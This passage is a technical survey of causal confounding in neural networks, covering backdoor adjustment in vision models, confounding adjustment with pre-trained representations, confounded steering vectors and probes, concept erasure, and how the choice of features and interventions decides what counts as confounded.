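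W_1 x + W_2 · E_z[g_y(z)]

where x is the region's feature vector, W_1 and W_2 are learned weights, and g_y(z) depends on the dictionary entry z and on the features of the neighbouring region whose label the network is predicting.

This differs from backdoor adjustment because the network never receives the value of z for a particular image. An analyst who adjusts for severity knows how severe each patient's illness was, and can estimate P(y | x, z) from patients with treatment x and severity z. Here every image comes with the same dictionary, and an attention mechanism weights its entries according to the neighbouring region, so the network's output need not match the P(y | x, z) in the formula. The added term may supply useful context, and Wang and colleagues report improvements on image captioning and two kinds of visual question answering, but better accuracy does not show that the method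 has removed confounding.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some confounders are not objects, but suggest that objects can serve as observed effects of a hidden confounder. For example, a toaster and a refrigerator indicate a kitchen. They also note that the dictionary might contain colliders, so they discard training examples in which a separate test of causal direction indicates a strong collider.

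*Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the knowledge in a pre-trained network as a confounder. The task is to learn new image classes from one or a few examples of each. One version of the method divides the network's features into equal blocks, such as eight blocks of 64 coordinates, takes each block as a level of the confounder, and averages the predictions from all the blocks with equal weights. Another version uses the average features of the pre-training classes.

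But the pre-trained network is the same for every image in the task, so it cannot create an association between two things that vary across images. Every image also has all eight blocks, so the blocks are not alternative values of a variable, unlike "mild" and "severe". Averaging over them amounts to combining eight classifiers that each use part of the features, which may explain why the method improved the baselines that Yue and colleagues tested. If the confounder were the pre-training data, adjusting for it would require access to the data. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) rejects backdoor adjustment because such datasets are often too large to access and stratify.

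Other published criticism concerns what these methods adjust for. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that the backdoor formula is hard to apply directly in machine learning because the confounder is unobserved, and lists the stand-ins researchers construct. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) gives an example of adjusting for too much. Every bird photographed against the sky had its wings unfolded, so an adjustment meant to remove the sky's influence also removed that of the wings, which a classifier should use. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2022), in *Pearl Causal Hierarchy on Image Data*, suggest that "intervention" itself may be ill-posed for images, because an instruction to spread a bird's wings, for example, does not specify how far.

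The dictionaries remain in use. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) builds one for a language model that also processes images, by averaging hidden features within each category. *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) fills its dictionary with encodings of correct answers picked at random from the training set, and it is hard to see what common cause such a selection would represent.

A method with a measured variable is on firmer ground. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, fits a linear regression for each feature X_j in the last hidden layer, with label Y and a recorded nuisance variable C:

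X_j = μ_j + β_jY Y + β_jC C + W_j

Here W_j is the residual. Subtracting the estimated β_jC C from the feature, in both training and test images, removes the linear influence of C. Chaibub Neto tested this on images of handwritten digits, labelled 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9. In the training set, 98% of images had the colour associated with their label. Across test sets where this share fell from 98% to 10%, an unadjusted classifier became steadily less accurate, while the adjusted one stayed accurate. The adjustment reduced accuracy when colour and label were associated in the test set as they were in training, because colour then helped predict the label.

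Chaibub Neto assigned colour in this experiment on the basis of the label, so colour was strictly a mediator between label and image rather than a confounder, as a footnote acknowledges. The experiment was meant to imitate selection bias from conditioning on a collider, where colour and label are associated because of how somebody selected the images. For example, the photographs of cows might come from green French farms and those of camels from Middle Eastern deserts. The distinction matters little for a classifier that should ignore colour, but it would matter for estimating the label's total effect on the image, because subtracting a mediator's contribution removes part of that effect.

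### When treatment and outcome lie outside the network

An X-ray can reveal how severe a patient's disease is, and severity affects both the doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's recovery. An analyst who has the X-rays but no severity score can pass each image W through a pre-trained network and adjust for the resulting hidden activation, Z = φ(W). *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025) works out when this adjustment correctly estimates the effect of a treatment T on an outcome Y.

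They start by assuming that the image itself is sufficient for adjustment, so that no confounding remains after conditioning on W. The representation may then replace the image under any of three conditions, from weakest to strongest:

- **Validity:** for each treatment, averaging E[Y | T, Z] over all patients gives the same result as averaging E[Y | T, W].
- **Outcome mean sufficiency:** E[Y | T, Z] equals E[Y | T, W] for essentially every patient, so that the averages agree as well.
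- **Outcome distribution sufficiency:** once T and Z are known, the image contains no further information about Y.

Validity is necessary and sufficient for estimating the average effect. A representation can therefore discard a lot of information, such as the brand of the X-ray machine, if the average outcomes under each treatment remain correct.

Positivity is a much more reasonable requirement here than when the cause is a hidden unit, because the network does not compute the treatment. Two patients with identical representations can receive different treatments because of a doctor's habits or a shortage of beds, as long as these affect recovery only through the treatment. Schulte and colleagues require the probability of treatment given Z to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

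They also show that the choice of coordinates does not affect whether adjustment is valid. Suppose the next layer of the network computes AZ + b. Replacing Z with QZ, where Q is any invertible matrix, and A with AQ⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, so training on the output alone does not determine which coordinates the network uses. QZ works as well as Z for adjustment because it distinguishes exactly the same patients, so conditioning on either gives the same expected outcome for each patient. Z and QZ generate the same sigma-algebra, the collection of events whose occurrence we can determine from the representation.

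The choice of coordinates does matter when we estimate from a limited sample. Suppose the outcome depends on z_1 and not on z_2, and we rotate the two coordinates by 45 degrees to get u_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and u_2 = (z_1 − z_2)/√2. Then z_1 = (u_1 + u_2)/√2, so the outcome depends on both new coordinates. Schulte and colleagues prove that almost every invertible linear map destroys this sparsity, where only some coordinates have nonzero coefficients. Almost every such map also destroys additivity, where a nonlinear function is a sum of separate functions of each coordinate. In the same example, z_1² becomes u_1²/2 + u_1u_2 + u_2²/2, which is not additive because it includes the product u_1u_2. We then have little reason to expect good results from methods such as the lasso, which favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients, or decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a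 time.

Their experiments support this. They used 50,000 film reviews, which the language model BERT converted into 768-dimensional vectors, and 5,863 chest X-rays of children, which an image network converted into 1,024-dimensional vectors. They simulated treatments and outcomes that both depended on the label, for example by making children with pneumonia more likely to receive treatment and less likely to do well. They then used double machine learning, which fits one model for the outcome and another for the probability of treatment, and combines them so that the bias depends on the product of their errors. The estimates remained strongly biased when the two models were lasso or random forests, but were unbiased with ordinary linear models that had no sparsity penalty.

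More complicated confounding needs more flexible models, which need much more data in high dimensions. For a function with s bounded derivatives and d inputs, the best achievable error shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+d)), where n is the sample size. Double machine learning typically needs each model's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which requires s to be greater than d/2. With 1,024 coordinates, that would mean more than 512 derivatives. But the X-ray vectors lie close to a curved surface of about 12 dimensions, and an invertible linear map does not change a surface's dimension, so more than six derivatives would be enough. Schulte and colleagues still consider such smoothness requirements demanding, so they also assume that the function is built from simpler functions with few inputs each, and prove that neural networks can exploit this structure.

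### Keeping confounders while keeping overlap

As in large observational studies, a more detailed representation of a text captures more of the confounding but reduces the overlap between treated and untreated groups. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, use sparse autoencoders to ease this trade-off. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a vector from features that are mostly zero for any given input. Zhong and colleagues train one on text embeddings, with 128 features, at most 32 of which are active for each text. They use the lasso to select features that predict treatment, then test on held-out data whether the remaining features improve the prediction. If they do, the researchers select more.

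This use of the lasso is compatible with Schulte and colleagues' argument. They show that it is unreasonable to assume sparsity in arbitrary coordinates, whereas the autoencoder searches for coordinates in which that assumption might be reasonable. However, selecting features because they predict treatment can also bring in instrumental variables, which VanderWeele advised leaving out. Adjusting for these variables reduces overlap without removing any confounding. Zhong and colleagues leave selecting features by their association with the outcome to future work.

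They tested the procedure on 18,331 newsgroup posts and 62,007 European Union legal documents. The texts and their topic labels were real, but the treatments and outcomes were simulated, with a true effect of 2. The analysis had no access to the labels that created the confounding. One estimator, matching, sorts each feature into coarse bins and compares treated and untreated texts in the same bin on every feature. The table gives averages over 100 simulations. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

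| Hidden confounder | Bias, unadjusted | Bias, all features | Coverage | Treated texts kept | Bias, selected features | Coverage | Treated texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing posts | 0.153 | 0.036 | 91% | 0.3% | 0.031 | 65% | 15% |
| Religion posts | 0.087 | 0.006 | 92% | 0.4% | 0.039 | 70% | 82% |
| Three post classes | 0.157 | 0.021 | 95% | 0.3% | 0.027 | 77% | 5% |
| Five legal labels | 0.286 | 0.034 | 92% | 0.3% | 0.031 | 91% | 0.4% |

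Matching on all 128 features removes most of the bias but leaves fewer than one in 200 treated texts with a match. Selection keeps many more of the newsgroup posts but lowers coverage, probably because a larger matched sample gives narrower intervals around estimates that are still slightly biased. For the legal documents, which can have several labels, selection hardly improves overlap. An older method based on topic models had similar bias there (0.034) and kept 21% of the treated texts, but its coverage was only 59%.

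Discarding over 99% of the treated texts does little harm in these simulations because the treatment has the same effect on every text. If effects varied, the estimate would apply only to the few matched texts, which might be unusual.

Double machine learning uses all the texts, but its intervals missed the true effect in all four settings. When applied directly to the original embeddings, it did worse than no adjustment. For the computing posts, its bias was 0.187, compared with 0.153 without adjustment. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the treatment and outcome models need more careful tuning. Lost sparsity is probably not the explanation, because they used a linear outcome model and a penalty on the treatment model that does not change when the coordinates are rotated.

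One advantage of the autoencoder is that people can inspect its features. When religion was the hidden confounder, the procedure regularly selected a feature for explicit references to Bible scripture. If none of the selected features had concerned religion, an analyst would have had reason to distrust the adjustment. The number of selected features can also be a warning sign. With a 32-feature autoencoder, the procedure selected nearly all the features in the three-class and five-label settings, which suggests that 32 were too few to represent the confounders. With 128 features and three classes, it selected between 22 and 109, depending on the random seed. Zhong and colleagues think that many features encode the same underlying topic, so different subsets can serve the same purpose.

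## Probes and steering vectors fitted to correlated data

Interpretability researchers usually call a direction confounded when the attribute they wanted to capture was correlated with another one in their data. If the examples used to fit an "age" direction are mostly young women and old men, the direction will encode gender as well as age. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) reports this problem in image generation, where making people look older also changed their apparent gender.

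This is confounding in the textbook sense if the cause is an attribute of the prompt and the outcome is the hidden activation. In the invented network, topic (T) and rudeness (R) agree on 80% of prompts, and the two units are a = T and b = R. The mean activation (a, b) is (1, 0.8) for political prompts and (0, 0.2) for the others. A steering vector for topic is usually computed as the difference between these means, which is (1, 0.6). But changing a prompt's topic without changing its rudeness would change the activation by only (1, 0). The extra 0.6 in b comes from the backdoor path T ← common source → R → b.

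Adding this "topic" vector to the activation raises y by 0.6, although topic has no effect on y. The vector is mislabeled, since part of it represents rudeness. The measurement is not confounded, because the researcher intervened and y did rise.

### Comparing like with like

Backdoor adjustment works here because rudeness does not determine the topic. The political and non-political means differ by (1, 0) both among rude prompts and among polite prompts, so the average difference is (1, 0). Balancing the dataset so that all four kinds of prompt are equally common gives the same answer, but it can discard much of the data. Only 100 of the 1,000 prompts are political but polite, so a balanced subset would keep 400.

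If politics itself makes writers rude, rudeness is a mediator, and (1, 0.6) is the total effect of topic on the activation. A researcher who wants a direction for topic alone would still stratify by rudeness, but would be estimating a direct effect.

Matched examples are another way to compare like with like. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) recommends contrasting alternatives for the same input, where the dataset provides them, to reduce confounding by content. The examples in each pair must still differ only in the intended attribute, but two answers can easily differ in length or tone as well.

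Sometimes the correlated attribute is the model's own answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines steering vectors computed from successes and failures at judging whether one sentence contradicts another. On contradictory pairs, success meant answering "contradiction" and failure nearly always meant answering "entailment", so the vector mostly encoded a preference for one label. One suggested remedy is to balance successes and failures across classes, which requires other kinds of sentence pair because the correct answer for a contradictory pair is always "contradiction". Another is to remove the components of the vector that directly affect the output labels, but the successes and failures used to compute it would still differ in the model's answer.

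Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much a correlated topic can reduce a steering vector's effectiveness. They sorted examples of ten concepts into five topic clusters, then compared a dataset with the natural mix of topics to one of equal size in which about 90% of examples came from one cluster. The steering vector was the concept's mean activation minus the average of all the class means. With the skewed data, its cosine similarity to the topic direction was 0.849, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the known topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583.

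Their own method does not need topic labels. For each class c, it computes a scatter matrix S_c, which records how far that class's activations lie from a common centre in each direction. It then forms

A = S_target − r · (average S_c of the other classes)

and projects the steering vector onto the leading eigenvectors of A. These are the directions in which the target class is spread out and the others are not. With the skewed data, the method scored 0.543, or 88% of its score with the natural mix.

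This filter is useful, but it does not adjust for topic, and it needs suitable comparison classes. In the invented network, political and non-political prompts have identical scatter matrices, so with r = 1 the matrix A is zero and provides no basis for separating topic from rudeness.

Deleting a direction also works only if the direction is estimated correctly. Suppose a researcher estimates the rudeness direction from the unbalanced prompts. By symmetry, the estimate is (0.6, 1). Removing its component from the topic vector (1, 0.6) leaves a multiple of (1, −0.6), which lowers y when it should leave y unchanged.

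### Probe weights and differences of means

Researchers can also take a direction from the weights of a probe. The table compares the two methods in four versions of the example, with each vector scaled so that its first coordinate is 1. The correct topic direction is (1, 0) in all four versions.

| Units and prompts | Difference of means | Least-squares probe |
|---|---|---|
| a = T, b = R, correlated prompts | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
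| a = T, b = R, balanced prompts | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| a = T + noise, b = R, correlated prompts | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0.94) |
| a = T + N, b = N, with N unrelated to topic | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

In the first row, the probe succeeds without balancing because *a* predicts the topic perfectly, so *b* adds no information. In the third row, *a* is noisy, and the noise has the same variance as *T*. Rudeness therefore provides extra evidence about the topic. The probe uses it, which makes the resulting vector even more contaminated than the difference of means.

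In the last row, N might be the prompt length. The probe subtracts b from a to cancel the length and recover the topic, T. This reads the topic well, but steering along (1, −1) is a bad way to change the topic because it lowers y by 1. The difference of means is correct here because N has the same average for both topics.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) make this argument for image classifiers. They replace the probe's weights with a "pattern", the covariance between the activations and the label divided by the variance of the label. For a binary label, this is proportional to the difference between the two classes' mean activations. To test the pattern, they inserted artificial features such as timestamps into images and measured each feature's true direction from pairs of images with and without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the pattern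 was closer than the probe's weights to the true direction, while the probe was better at separating the two sets of images.

Their argument covers distractors that are unrelated to the label. Rudeness, which is correlated with topic, counts as part of the pattern. A formula from neuroimaging, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses to interpret brain signals, makes this explicit. It converts a decoder's weights W into a pattern

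A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

where Σ_x is the covariance of the recorded signals and Σ_ŝ that of the decoder's output. Applied to the correct probe in the table's first row, it turns (1, 0) back into (1, 0.6).

Good steering performance is weak evidence that a direction contains only the intended attribute. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, using 36 datasets. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so at least some must have contained components that had little to do with the behaviour or did not affect the score.

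### What control tasks can detect

Early critics of probing worried instead that a powerful probe might learn a task from its own training data, so its accuracy would be weak evidence about the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

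A linear probe on the first layer of the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its extra capacity mostly made it better at memorising.

A control task does not detect confounding between attributes. For example, a probe with access only to b predicts topic with 80% accuracy by reading rudeness. On a control task, where each prompt has a random label, its accuracy would be close to 50%, so its selectivity would be about 30 points even though it doesn't read topic at all. Random labels are unrelated to both the intended attribute and everything correlated with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the target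 property.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe's capacity. The random tags depend on each word's identity, so control accuracy may also reflect how easy that identity is to read from the representation. Consistent with this concern, Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower tagging accuracy than the first but higher selectivity (31.4), and they suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

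A more recent version of the test addresses one confounder, position in the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) patches hidden activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which the model has to answer immediately, and uses a probe to predict which activations will produce the correct answer. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so the probe could do well just by detecting position. To test this, the paper shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate.

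On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged an AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, and the shuffled probes averaged 0.552. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. Position therefore explains only a little of the probes' performance. The shuffle is a form of stratification that controls only for position. Some questions are probably easier than others, and a probe that detected easy questions would also pass this test.

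Mehrafarin and Konstas build their steering directions from mean activations instead of probe weights. Each direction is the average successful activation for a question minus half the average failed one. Both averages come from the same chain of reasoning, so the question cannot explain the contrast. Rotating the model's activation to point in this direction raised Llama's mean accuracy on immediate answers from 46% to 85%. However, the success labels depend on the correct answer, so the directions may partly encode that answer. Averaging the directions over a task gave no improvement, which is consistent with this.

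### Removing a concept to see whether the network uses it

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, is meant to test whether a network uses a concept that a probe can read. Researchers remove the concept from the activations and measure how the model's performance changes. The original removal method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe for the concept, deletes the direction that the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds.

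In the invented network, the first probe for topic is (1, 0), so the first step removes a and leaves b. The output is unchanged, which is the right result. But b still predicts the topic with 80% accuracy, so the procedure continues and removes b in the second step. The output is now the same for every prompt, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had been using the topic.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that removal can do damage at the first step, even if the concept's own features predict it perfectly. The proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose a is 2 for polite political prompts and −1 for rude non-political ones, and is otherwise as before. Then a alone still separates the topics perfectly, with a gap of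 1. But a probe that weights a and b equally widens the gap to about 1.41, so training selects it. Deleting that direction removes some information about rudeness along with the information about topic.

Their experiments used classifiers trained on examples with a single value of the concept, so the classifiers did not rely on it. Removing the concept should have left them unchanged. In one dataset, the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Removal reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tested except zero. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

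Stopping the removal early did not reliably help. In a synthetic task where the two labels agreed on 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy first dropped at about the seventh removal step. By then, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a drop in performance is not sound evidence that the model used the concept.

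LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the repeated projections with a single formula. It makes the smallest average change to the activations that prevents any linear probe from predicting the concept. This avoids gradually destroying other information, but the correlation still affects the result. After erasure, b must have the same mean on political and non-political prompts. In the example, LEACE sets a to 0.5 and replaces b with b − 0.6(a − 0.5), which lowers y by 0.3 on political prompts and raises it by 0.3 on the rest. If the researcher fits LEACE to balanced prompts, it leaves b unchanged.

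In 2024, Canby and colleagues proposed judging such interventions by their completeness (how thoroughly they change the target attribute) and selectivity (how little they change other attributes, which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity). They found a trade-off between the two. Measuring either one requires data in which the attributes vary independently. In the example, a probe trained on the original prompts still predicts topic with 80% accuracy after the first projection, so the removal appears incomplete, but its accuracy on balanced prompts would be 50%.

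### Finding the confounder's direction within one class

A researcher can also find the direction of a known confounder and remove its influence, rather than correcting the direction for the attribute of interest. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods of this kind on image classifiers. For a network that judges whether people are smiling but has learned to rely on a watermark, they stratify by class, computing the watermark's direction from images of one class only, such as smiling faces. In the invented network, comparing rude and polite prompts among political ones gives the correct rudeness direction, (0, 1), whereas comparing them among all prompts gives (0.6, 1).

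P-ClArC projects out this direction and can also retrain the later layers. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the direction. These steps change the classifier, and only the way of estimating the direction is an adjustment. DFR instead retrains the last layer on a balanced set of images. CFKD generates altered images and adds to the training set those in which the confounder changed but the true class did not.

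The table shows four of the nine settings, with accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and confounder.

| Task and confounder | Uncorrected | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
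| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Balancing did poorly in the first two rows, probably because it had too little data. The confounder agreed with the class in 98% of the images, leaving eight training images of each rare combination, so the balanced set contained only 32 images. Balancing did much better on the follicles, where it had 372. Directions fitted within one class can also have too little data, since one of the two means may be computed from only eight images. Most validation sets had just two images of each rare combination, which made it hard to tune any of the methods.

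All of these methods except CFKD also need labels for the confounder. When Delzer and Bender tried to infer the labels by clustering explanations of the network's decisions, the results were good enough to use in only five of the nine settings.

CFKD had an advantage over the other methods because it used outside labels. It needs a person or model to label whether an altered image still belongs to its original class, and this study used a network trained on unbiased data. With these labels, CFKD can fill in combinations of attributes that are missing from the dataset. Adjustment cannot do this, and it fails entirely for attributes that never vary separately.

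### Restricting probes to directions that affect the output

Another recent approach keeps the correlated data but limits which directions a probe may use. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four language models, using texts that express each concept and neutral texts for comparison. At each activation h, they computed

G = JᵀFJ

where J describes how small changes in h change the model's scores for the next token, and F how changes in the scores change the probabilities. The leading eigenvectors of G are the directions to which the output is most sensitive. Shafran and Geva averaged G over many texts and positions, then trained a linear probe that had to stay within the space of the top eigenvectors, up to 128 of them. They call the result a causal probe.

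The restricted probes steered better than ordinary probes, with a median improvement of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Their median accuracy at detecting the concept was only slightly lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8%. Ordinary probes therefore seem to rely partly on directions that the rest of the network hardly uses. The restricted probes often did about as well as differences of means, which had 26% more influence on the output than ordinary probes.

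The restriction ensures that a direction affects the output, but not that the concept causes the effect. In the invented network, the output depends only on b, so a restricted probe for topic would have to be (0, 1). It would detect political prompts with 80% accuracy and strongly affect the output, even though it represents only rudeness. Shafran and Geva reduce this risk by scoring whether the generated text expresses the intended concept and remains fluent, but a vector that added both the concept and something correlated with it could still score well. Steering with the unrestricted probe, (1, 0), would leave the output unchanged, which would correctly show that topic has no effect on y.

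## How the choice of features decides what is confounded

In the invented network, where a = T, b = R and y = b, unit a is confounded. This verdict takes a and b as the variables, which seems natural because the architecture lists them. But a researcher who works with features could describe the same two numbers by half their sum and half their difference:

u = (a + b)/2, v = (a − b)/2

This loses no information, because a = u + v and b = u − v. The output becomes y = u − v.

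| Prompts | a | b | u | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 political and rude | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 400 neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 political but polite | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 rude, on other topics | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The mean of y equals u at each value of u (0, 0.5 and 1). If the researcher forces u to some value on every prompt and leaves v alone, the mean of y is again u, because the mean of v is zero. For v, the observed mean of y is 0.5 − v, and forcing v gives the same answer because the mean of u is 0.5. Association and effect therefore agree for both features. So a is confounded and u and v are not, even though the network, the prompts and the output are the same.

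This works because a and b have equal variances, which makes their sum and difference uncorrelated. Principal component analysis finds uncorrelated coordinates for any set of activations. If the output y is a linear function of the activation, the slope of y on each of those coordinates equals that coordinate's effect.

In the example, only the averages agree. When u is naturally 1, y is always 1. When the researcher forces u to 1, y is 0.5 on 100 of the prompts and 1.5 on another 100. Pearl's definition compares whole distributions, so by that standard some confounding remains. If a and b followed a joint normal distribution with equal variances, u and v would be independent and the confounding of u would disappear, but a would still be confounded.

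Those 200 runs also put the network into states that no prompt produces. For example, u = 1 and v = 0.5 means a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, although every prompt sets each unit to 0 or 1. Only four of the nine combinations of u and v occur, whereas all four combinations of a and b do. That is a reason to prefer a and b here, but it may not help much in a real network, where units take continuous values and most combinations of any set of features never occur.

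### What else stays fixed

A feature's effect also depends on which other features the description includes. Each row of the next table gives a feature, a companion feature, and the vector (change in a, change in b) that raises the feature by one without changing the companion. The association is the slope of y on the feature across the 1,000 prompts.

| Feature | Held fixed | Vector added | Effect on y | Association with y |
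|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.6 |
| a | w = b − 0.6a | (1, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| u | v | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| u | a | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| u | b | (2, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The feature w is the part of b that a does not predict, and its mean is 0.2 at both values of a. The vector (1, 0.6) from the difference of means is a contaminated topic vector when the features are a and b. If the features are a and w instead, adding the same vector changes a but not w, and a is not confounded.

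Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, points out that whether an action manipulates a given variable depends on which other variables the model includes. Spirtes also shows that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends this result to linear structural equation models and takes it to suggest that no set of causal variables is the "correct" one. *The problem of variable choice* (2016) agrees that different variables lead to different causal conclusions, but assumes that some choices are better than others. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that ill-defined variables can cause standard causal search methods to give wrong results.

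Sometimes a constraint makes it impossible to change one variable alone. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) consider the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must add up to 24. More work means less of something else, so the effect of longer work on health has no definite value until somebody specifies which other activities get less time. An attention head's weights have the same property because they always sum to one. The same is true of a, b and u if a researcher treats all three as variables, and of any list of features with more directions than the activation has coordinates.

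Interpretability researchers seldom say what they hold fixed. A common convention is to read a feature along a direction d and change it by adding a multiple of d, which leaves everything orthogonal to d unchanged. For u, this gives the third row of the table. But the result depends on how the units are scaled. Suppose the network stored 2T in unit a and the next layer halved its weight on that unit, so that the outputs stayed the same for every prompt. The direction for reading u would then be (1/4, 1/2), and moving along it would raise y by 1.6 per unit of u instead of 1.

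### Which actions count as interventions

Adding (1, 0.6) changes both a and b. Objecting that it is therefore not an intervention on a would be circular, for a reason Janzing and Garrido Mejia explain. An intervention on X should affect X directly and other variables only through X. To check this, we need to know the causal structure, which is what interventions were meant to reveal. To illustrate, they imagine a box with several dials and as many knobs, and ask whether a certain knob intervenes on a certain dial. If the dials show voltages, we can open the box and follow the wires, but we can't do this if they show a quantity like gross national product.

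Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, prove that the circularity can make a causal model impossible to refute. Suppose an action counts as a certain intervention exactly when its results match what the model predicts for that intervention. Then every model that fits the observational data passes every test, because an action with contrary results doesn't count. They also prove that four reasonable requirements together force this circular reading:

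- An action whose results match the model's prediction for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
- An action that creates dependencies ruled out by the causal diagram does not count as an intervention.

To avoid this problem, researchers have to give up at least one of these. For example, they could agree in advance that each action changes only one variable. A result that fits the model only if an action changed two variables would then count against the model.

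Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose defining causal structure in terms of a set of elementary actions. By their definition, X causes Y if each elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X unchanged and changes the relation. If some actions change only X and the others change only Y, a common cause must explain any association between X and Y.

They illustrate this with an urn of red and blue balls. A player may swap a ball of one colour for one of the other, add a red ball or remove one. A swap changes the number of both colours and preserves the total. Adding or removing a red ball changes the total but not the number of blue balls. The number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red balls. A swap treats the two colours alike, and it would not count as an intervention on blue if the player could not also change red alone.

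The same reasoning applies to a and b. If the elementary actions add multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), each action changes one unit, so the association between the units must come from a common cause. If they instead add multiples of (1, 0.6) and (0, 1), the definition implies that a causes b. Adding (1, 0.6) changes a and preserves the relation b = 0.6a + constant, while adding (0, 1) changes the constant and leaves a unchanged. Unit b is then a mediator, and the effect of 0.6 is real.

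There are several candidates for the elementary actions on a network:

- **Setting one unit.** The network's code computes each unit by its own formula, so this corresponds to opening the box and following the wires. Jørgensen and colleagues regard neural networks as a rare case in which interventions on individual activations seem unambiguous, because the network implements a causal model literally. This option favours a and b, but it doesn't help a researcher whose features are spread over many units.
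- **Adding a vector.** A researcher can add any vector with one line of code, so (1, 0) is no more elementary than (1, 0.6).
- **Editing the prompt.** Changing only the topic moves the activation by (1, 0), and changing only the rudeness moves it by (0, 1). This option relies on our sense of what counts as a single change to a text, and real edits may also alter the length or vocabulary.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia suggest that some actions are clearly simpler than others, but they do not give a general measure of simplicity. An example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows how much the measure can matter. A person can walk to one of three places on the left or three on the right. Two of the places on the left give a reward and one gives a penalty, so a model predicts that going left gives a reward two-thirds of the time. The model is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of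 the three places at random. If the simplest way is the shortest walk, the model is wrong, because the nearest place on the left is always the one with the penalty.

Jørgensen and colleagues also object that the proposal requires an elementary action for every variable. In the hospital example, perhaps nobody can change how severe a patient's illness is, but a model that includes severity can still correctly predict what happens when doctors change the treatment.

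### A cause and its exact copy

Some confounding cannot be detected without the right intervention. Suppose X̃ causes Y, and X is an exact copy of X̃, such as the reading on a perfectly accurate instrument. X has no effect on Y, but Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that no algorithm can distinguish it from the cause by passive observation. The difference matters only when somebody can change X̃ or X without changing the other.

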